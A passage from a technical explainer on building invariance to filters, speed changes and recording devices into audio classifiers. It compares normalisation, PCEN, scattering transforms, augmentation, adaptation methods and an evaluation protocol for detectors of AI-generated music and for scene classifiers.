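Researchers can test whether embeddings keep information about the category by training a new classifier on embeddings of some filtered recordings and testing it on embeddings of others. High accuracy shows that the information survived, but low accuracy is harder to interpret, because the information may be present in a form that the new classifier cannot use. For example, an invertible network preserves all the information in its input, including any about the category, even when a simple classifier performs badly on its embeddings.

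## Can the missing invariance be built in or trained?

Developers can make classifiers much less sensitive to filters, rooms and speed changes by building the invariance into the features and the network or by training on altered recordings. A built-in invariance can hold for very strong changes, but only of the kind the designer anticipated, and it discards part of the signal. Training can cover any change that a developer can simulate, but it protects less well against other changes.

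### Subtracting the average spectrum

A short, fixed filter adds a constant to each band of a log spectrogram, the same in every frame, so subtracting each band's mean over the recording removes the filter's effect. The removal is exact if the filter's gain is uniform within each band, no noise enters after the filter, and the software sets no minimum for the spectrogram's values.

In the two-band toy example, subtraction sets both mean levels to zero before and after equalisation, so the two versions of the track become identical. But it also sets both means to zero for every other track. The toy classifier uses only the difference between the two means, so it would give every track a score of -0.4 and never output "hip hop".

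In *Domain Generalization with Relaxed Instance Frequency-wise Normalization for Multi-device Acoustic Scene Classification* (2022), Kim, Yang and colleagues measured this trade-off on recordings of ten everyday scenes. They trained simple classifiers on only the mean and spread of each frequency band inside a network. The classifiers could tell which device had made the recording, but the same statistics also helped them identify the scene.

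They then normalised each band fully, subtracting its mean μ_f and dividing by its standard deviation σ_f, both at the input and after each stage of the network. A relaxed version mixes this with a normalisation that uses a single mean μ and standard deviation σ for all bands:

output = λ · (x - μ)/σ + (1 - λ) · (x - μ_f)/σ_f

The table gives the percentage of correct labels, averaged over six devices that appeared in the training data and three that did not. PCEN is a method explained below.

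| Normalisation | Known devices | Unknown devices |
|---|---|---|
| None added | 72.3 | 62.0 |
| Band averages of the whole training set | 73.2 | 62.5 |
| One mean for all bands (λ = 1) | 73.0 | 60.9 |
| Each band fully (λ = 0) | 72.6 | 69.4 |
| Relaxed (λ = 0.5) | 75.4 | 70.8 |
| PCEN | 69.7 | 67.7 |

Normalising with averages from the training set hardly helped, because they cannot undo a filter. Full normalisation raised accuracy on unknown devices by seven points. The relaxed version raised it further, even though it leaves about half of the filter's effect on the balance between bands and so is not invariant. On one known device, a small camera, full normalisation lowered accuracy from 74.3% to 67.8%, while with the relaxed version it was 74.5%. *Domain Generalization on Efficient Acoustic Scene Classification using Residual Normalization* (2021) also adds part of the unnormalised input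 back to recover useful information that full normalisation removes.

### Dividing by the recent past

A device that listens continuously can't wait for the end of a recording to compute its mean. Per-channel energy normalisation, or PCEN, uses a running average instead. Wang, Getreuer and colleagues (2016), in *Trainable Frontend For Robust and Far-Field Keyword Spotting*, introduced it for devices that respond to "Ok Google". If E(t, f) is the energy in band f at frame t, then

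M(t, f) = (1 - s) · M(t - 1, f) + s · E(t, f)

PCEN(t, f) = (E(t, f) / (ε + M(t, f))^α + δ)^r - δ^r

M is the running average. With s = 0.025 it covers roughly the last 40 frames, or 0.4 seconds. The small constant ε prevents division by zero, α sets how strongly the average is divided out, and δ and r compress the result. Wang and colleagues used α = 0.98, δ = 2 and r = 0.5.

A filter that multiplies the energy in a band by G also multiplies M by G. If ε is negligible, the ratio changes only by a factor of G^(1 - α), so a 10 dB cut shrinks to 0.2 dB. The level of a steady sound also has little effect on the output. Raising a constant hum by 60 dB, from an energy of 1 to 1,000,000, changes the output only from 0.32 to 0.41. The output mostly reflects the starts of sounds and other changes in level.

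On speech re-recorded in a car, at a setting that allowed one false alarm in ten hours, PCEN missed about 14 percentage points fewer keywords than log-mel features did. The log-mel system had been trained at varied loudness and did worse without that training. PCEN did about as well without it, so the design replaced the training, at least for loudness. These recordings combine distance, noise and the car's acoustics, so they don't isolate the effect of a filter. The comparison by Kim and colleagues comes closer to isolating it, and there PCEN improved results by almost six points on unknown devices but lowered them by 2.6 on known ones.

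PCEN remains in use. *EdgeSpot* (2026), a small keyword spotter, became more accurate on a dataset from outside its training data when its developers added PCEN and changed nothing else. In *Adaptive Per-Channel Energy Normalization Front-end for Robust Audio Signal Processing* (2025), Meng, Sethu and colleagues let a small network reset α and the exponent at every frame. When the training and test data both contained background voices, music and sudden loudness changes, this raised accuracy from 40.0% with fixed settings to 55.8% on everyday sounds, and from 43.1% to 46.5% on music genres. They did not test filters. A network that can lower α whenever this helps on the training data may lose some of PCEN's protection against filtering.

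### The scattering transform

Subtracting a mean keeps the changes in each band's level but leaves it to the classifier to make sense of them. The scattering transform of Andén and Mallat measures these changes directly:

1. Split the sound into narrow bands with wavelets, which are short oscillations that act as band-pass filters. There are eight bands to an octave.
2. Take the modulus of each band's output, which leaves its envelope, a curve that follows how loud the band is.
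3. Average the envelope over a window of length T. This gives the first-order coefficient S₁(λ₁), the average level of the band at frequency λ₁.
4. Pass the unaveraged envelope through a second set of wavelets, take the modulus again and average. This gives the second-order coefficient S₂(λ₁, λ₂), which measures how strongly that band's level fluctuates at rate λ₂.

The second pass recovers some of what the averaging removed. In speech recordings, with a 23 ms window, first-order coefficients held 94.5% of the energy and second-order coefficients held 4.8%. With a 370 ms window, the shares were 34.9% and 53.3%.

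If a filter's gain |H| is nearly constant across a band, it multiplies the band's whole envelope by that gain, and therefore both coefficients:

S₁ → |H(λ₁)| · S₁ and S₂ → |H(λ₁)| · S₂

The ratio S₂/S₁ stays the same. Suppose a band's level alternates between 1 and 3, so it fluctuates by 1 around an average of 2. A filter that halves the level makes it alternate between 0.5 and 1.5, so it fluctuates by 0.5 around an average of 1. The fluctuation is half the average in both cases.

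Andén and Mallat give a condition for this cancellation. The width of the band, in radians per second, must be much smaller than

1 / ∫ |t| · |h(t)| dt

where h is the filter's impulse response. An echo of half the original's amplitude after 1 ms makes this limit 2,000 radians per second, or about 320 Hz. A band is about an eighth as wide as its centre frequency, so the guarantee covers bands well below 2.5 kHz. If the echo arrives after 300 ms, the figure drops from 2.5 kHz to 8.5 Hz, and no audible band qualifies.

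The cancellation also applies only to the ratio. Andén and Mallat divide the first-order coefficients by the recording's overall loudness, which removes the effect of a volume control but not that of an equaliser. Their classifiers received both orders, so a filter still changed part of the input. This may be why removing inaudible frequencies from GTZAN hurt even the systems that used second-order features. A classifier that received only the ratios would resist smooth filters, but it would have no information about a sound's average spectrum.

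Andén and Mallat reported 91.4% accuracy for their best system on GTZAN, but this does not show that the built-in invariances worked as intended. In *Re-Evaluating the Scattering Transform*, Rodríguez-Algarra and Sturm (2015) compared results for each genre on a random split and on a cleaned-up split with no artist in both the training and test sets. On the cleaned-up split, accuracy was about 49 percentage points lower on average for rock but rose to 100% for classical.

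### Following a pattern along a logarithmic axis

An equaliser changes the heights of a spectrum, while a speed change moves everything in it sideways. Playing a recording α times as fast multiplies every frequency by α, which defeated the detector that looks for a music generator's spectral peaks at fixed frequencies. Dugelay and colleagues designed a replacement around the rule that

log(αf) = log f + log α

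On a logarithmic frequency axis, every peak therefore moves by the same distance. Let A(s) be the pattern of peaks in a recording s, let ξ be log-frequency, and let T_α be the speed change. Then

A(T_α s)(ξ) = A(s)(ξ - log α)

This is equivariance, because the pattern moves predictably and keeps its shape. The detector computes the pattern by averaging the spectrum over time, resampling it to 1,920 steps per octave and subtracting a smooth baseline. Speeding a song up by a semitone then moves every peak by 160 steps.

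The detector next slides a learned template w along the pattern x and measures how well they match at each position k, an operation called cross-correlation:

z_k = Σⱼ wⱼ · x_(j + k)

It keeps only the best match, a step called max-pooling, and turns it into a probability:

p = 1 / (1 + e^(-(max z + b)))

where b is a learned constant. Taking the maximum discards the position, which makes the answer invariant. The position isn't wasted, because it gives the speed. For songs from the generator Suno v5, the estimated speed was off by 0.0004 on average, where normal speed is 1. During training, an additional penalty for placing the best match at the wrong speed slightly improved detection.

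The invariance is not quite exact, because the detector only analyses frequencies from 5 to 16 kHz in these songs. At 1.4 times normal speed, any peak that was above 11.4 kHz moves out of range.

The table compares this detector with the older one, which Dugelay and colleagues rebuilt. It shows F1 scores for songs played at 0.7 to 1.4 times normal speed.

| Detector | Training recordings | Suno v5 | Suno v3.5 | Udio |
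|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed frequencies | unaltered | 0.008 | 0.004 | 0.021 |
| Fixed frequencies | speed changes | 0.675 | 0.782 | 0.842 |
| Sliding template | unaltered | 0.732 | 0.754 | 0.574 |
| Sliding template | speed changes | 0.986 | 0.983 | 0.855 |

For Suno, the design and the training helped about equally on their own, and together they nearly solved the problem. For Udio, most of the improvement came from training, and the design added only 0.013.

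With the speed changes, the supposedly invariant detector had an F1 score of 0.732. Its precision was 0.993, so it must have detected only about 58% of the AI-generated songs, though it rarely misclassified a human-made one. Its AUC was 0.986, so it still almost always gave an AI-generated song a higher score than a human-made one. The speed changes had lowered the scores of many AI-generated songs below a threshold chosen for unaltered music, and a new threshold would recover much of the loss.

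Pitch shifting was a harder test, because it combines the change of frequency with a stretching of time that the detector's design does not cover. Even the template detector trained on speed changes found only about 16% of pitch-shifted songs from Suno v5, with an F1 score of 0.279, although its AUC was still 0.963. Dugelay and colleagues did not test equalisation, compression of loud passages or codecs, though an equaliser should do little harm, for the same reason as with the older detector. They also had to train the detector on each generator, because every generator's design leaves its own pattern.

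### Training on altered recordings

Augmentation adds altered copies of the training recordings, with their original labels. *Frequency Dynamic Convolutions for Sound Event Detection* (2025) describes *FilterAugment*, which picks random frequency bands in each log-mel spectrogram and raises or lowers each one by a random number of decibels. This is almost the same as random equalisation, by the constant-offset rule, but takes less computation than filtering the audio. Masking, a more common method, deletes bands completely, whereas FilterAugment leaves weakened evidence in the bands it lowers.

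Real equipment has less regular frequency-response curves. In *Device-Robust Acoustic Scene Classification via Impulse Response Augmentation*, Morocutti, Schmid and colleagues (2023) filtered training recordings with the impulse responses of 66 microphones, many of them vintage models. They compared this with Freq-MixStyle, which replaces the average and spread of each frequency band in a recording with a mixture of its own values and another recording's. According to Schmid and colleagues, these two methods were the most common ways of handling new recording devices in the DCASE challenges of 2023 and 2024.

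The table shows percentage accuracy on one-second clips. Most of the training recordings came from device A, and none came from the three unknown devices. CP-ResNet is a convolutional network trained from scratch, and PaSST is a larger network pretrained on YouTube audio.

| Augmentation | CP-ResNet, device A | CP-ResNet, unknown | PaSST, device A | PaSST, unknown |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 70.8 | 48.3 | 71.8 | 55.9 |
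| Microphone responses | 70.9 | 52.9 | 71.6 | 58.5 |
| Freq-MixStyle | 71.7 | 57.9 | 71.8 | 58.0 |
| Both | 69.2 | 59.3 | 70.2 | 59.2 |

With both methods, the smaller network gained 11 points on unknown devices and lost 1.5 on device A. PaSST was already more robust, and with ten-second clips the microphone responses raised its accuracy on unknown devices only from 74.3% to 75.0%. Morocutti and colleagues attribute this to the variety of microphones used to record YouTube videos, which had already served as augmentation.

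None of the test devices was among the 66 microphones, so the protection carried over to new frequency responses. It may not carry over to other kinds of change. The detector that Dugelay and colleagues trained on speed changes scored 0.986 on new speeds in the same range but 0.279 on pitch shifts, though a listener might consider the two effects closely related.

### Requiring the same answer

Augmentation penalises a network for a wrong label on an altered recording. A consistency loss penalises it for giving the original and the altered version different outputs. A typical training objective is

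loss = -log P(correct label) + c · D(P, Q)

where P and Q are the network's label probabilities for the two versions, D is a measure of their difference such as the Kullback-Leibler divergence, and c is a chosen weight. The second term needs no label, so a developer can also compute it for unlabelled recordings.

Without the first term, a network could get a perfect score by predicting "rock" every time. A milder version of this problem appeared in *AnchorPrompt*, where consistency improved more reliably than accuracy.

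There is much less evidence for consistency losses than for augmentation as a defence against filters. Morocutti and colleagues cite work by Primus and colleagues that trained a network's hidden layers to respond alike to simultaneous recordings from different devices, but this method needs such recordings. *DHAuDS* (Shao, Liao and colleagues, 2025) tested a consistency loss on unlabelled clips with noise, stretched time or shifted pitch, rather than filtering. The loss required equal outputs for two copies of a clip shifted in time, and was combined with a term that rewards confident and varied predictions.

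Performance rose in all 24 combinations of network, dataset and difficulty. AMAuT, for example, went from 82.9% to 88.9% on spoken commands. The loss used time shifts, which were not among the alterations in the test, so the gain did not depend on simulating the test alterations. But Shao and colleagues did not test the consistency term alone. The network had also adapted to clips with the same kind of alteration as the test clips, and they did not check whether adapting to noise helps with pitch shifts.

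### Adapting to unlabelled recordings

Someone who knows where a classifier will be used can collect unlabelled recordings there. In *Mic Drop*, Dileep, Singh and colleagues (2026) compared several ways to use such recordings. They trained scene classifiers on device A, adapted a separate copy to each of five other devices, and tested each copy on the device it was adapted to. In DANN, a second network is trained to predict from the embedding which device made a recording, and the encoder is trained to make that prediction fail while still identifying the scenes on device A. SHOT adapts the encoder without the original training data, by making the classifier's predictions on the new recordings confident but varied. The table gives the average accuracy on ten-second clips from the five devices.

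| Method | Uses recordings from the new device | PaSST | MobileNetV3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| No adaptation | no | 62.8 | 49.3 |
| Microphone responses | no | 68.1 | 61.1 |
| SHOT | yes | 67.7 | 59.3 |
| DANN | yes | 74.9 | 63.4 |

The two unadapted networks scored 82.5% and 83.0% on device A. DANN recovered more than half of the accuracy PaSST had lost. For MobileNetV3, a smaller network, using microphone responses worked nearly as well as DANN and required no recordings from the new device.

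Adapting PaSST models to a single device lowered their accuracy on device A. Dileep and colleagues then trained a MobileNetV3 to imitate two of these models, one adapted to device B and one to device C. It scored 68.4% on B and 77.2% on C, compared with 53.5% and 72.0% for a MobileNetV3 trained only on A. On A it scored 82.1%, compared with 83.0%. Some of the gain on B and C may come from imitating a stronger network. Dileep and colleagues did not test the imitating model on a device that was new to both of the models it imitated.

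Test-time adaptation changes the classifier while it is in use. A well-known method, TENT, adjusts a few of the network's internal settings to make its predictions more confident. In the experiments of Shao and colleagues, it lowered performance in 14 of 16 combinations. The PANNs network's accuracy on spoken commands fell from 74.8% to 3.9%, little better than guessing. *An Investigation of Test-time Adaptation for Audio Classification under Background Noise* (2025) also reports that classifiers adapted with TENT made significantly more errors on spoken commands than unadapted ones under each of three kinds of noise.

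A likely reason is that a network can easily become completely confident without being right, for example by giving every clip the same label. SHOT rewards varied predictions to prevent this. Shao and colleagues did not test equalisation, which might be easier to adapt to than noise because a filter destroys less information.

### When timbre is part of the answer

Suppose a filter can turn the average spectrum of a French horn into that of a saxophone. A classifier that is invariant to this filter can't tell the two instruments apart by their average spectra, so it has to use something else, such as how their notes begin. It may have no other cue for labels such as "bright" or "lo-fi".

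Limiting the invariance to mild filters does not avoid the problem. Suppose a filter T raises the treble by 1 dB, and a classifier F satisfies F(Tx) = F(x) for every recording x. Applying T twelve times can't change the label either, so the classifier is also invariant to a 12 dB change. A classifier that should keep its label after a small change but not after a large one has to switch somewhere in between. The realistic aim is to keep that point away from most real recordings, which is a weaker property than invariance. This may be why relaxed normalisation works, since it reduces the filter's effect without erasing the average spectrum.

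Exact invariance suits a detector of AI-generated music better, because changing the speed of an AI-generated song doesn't make it human-made. For other tasks, the right amount of invariance depends on what the classifier has to identify. Andén and Mallat note that ignoring a shift of all frequencies helps a classifier recognise words from different speakers but removes information that identifies the speaker. They therefore let the classifier learn how much to average over frequency.

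Developers can also demand too much invariance by choosing too wide a range of effects. *Leave-One-EquiVariant* (2024), which aims to reduce the information that music embeddings lose through invariance training, uses low-pass filters with cutoffs from 7 kHz down to 150 Hz. A flute's lowest note is at about 260 Hz, so a network that must give similar embeddings to a flute solo before and after the 150 Hz filter has to ignore nearly everything that identifies the solo.

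### A test for average and worst-case errors

Researchers testing these methods should decide which changes count as irrelevant before anyone sees a classifier's answers. The following protocol would do this for equalisation and could be adapted to echoes and room acoustics.

1. **Fix the range.** Choose the task, the clips and a list of K filters, for instance random smooth curves limited to 3, 6 and 12 dB. Keep some kinds of effect out of all training and adaptation.
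2. **Ask listeners.** Have separate groups label the original and filtered clips, at the length the classifier receives. With scores near 90%, about 770 independent answers for each version would reduce the chance difference between groups to 3 percentage points. Drop any strength at which the listeners' answers change.
3. **Apply every filter to every clip.** Include the unfiltered version, and for a detector, filter both the genuine and the generated recordings.
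4. **Report two errors.** Let e be 1 if the classifier mislabels clip i under filter k, and 0 otherwise. For N clips,

average error = (1/NK) · Σᵢ Σₖ e(i, k)

worst-case error = (1/N) · Σᵢ maxₖ e(i, k)

Average error and worst-case error can differ greatly. With 100 clips and 20 filters, an average error of 5% means 100 mistakes in 2,000 answers. If five clips fail under every filter, the worst-case error is also 5%, but if every clip fails under exactly one filter, it is 100%. The average matters most to someone who streams music through an unknown loudspeaker, while the worst case matters to someone who expects people to try to fool a detector.

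Worst-case error never falls as K grows, so it means little unless the experimenters state K and use the same filters for every classifier. It is also a lower limit, because a search for harmful filters within the same range could find more errors. Listeners should hear a sample of the versions that caused errors, mixed with others, because some of the errors may come from the few filters that also confuse people.

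Averages should be reported with the results for each class and device. When Morocutti and colleagues trained CP-ResNet with both augmentations, the standard deviation of accuracy across devices fell from 7.7 to 3.3 points. Part of that fall came from lower accuracy on device A, which the standard deviation alone does not show.

Adaptation also helped less when the noise was more varied. Shao and colleagues found that it raised the accuracy of the speech model HuBERT on vocal sounds such as coughs and laughter by 21 percentage points with one noise at one level, but by 12.6 points with several noises at varying levels. They drew the alterations for adaptation and testing separately, which earlier studies often had not done, but applied both to the same original clips. A stricter test would adapt the classifier on one set of recordings and test it on another, with some effects that are new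 to it.
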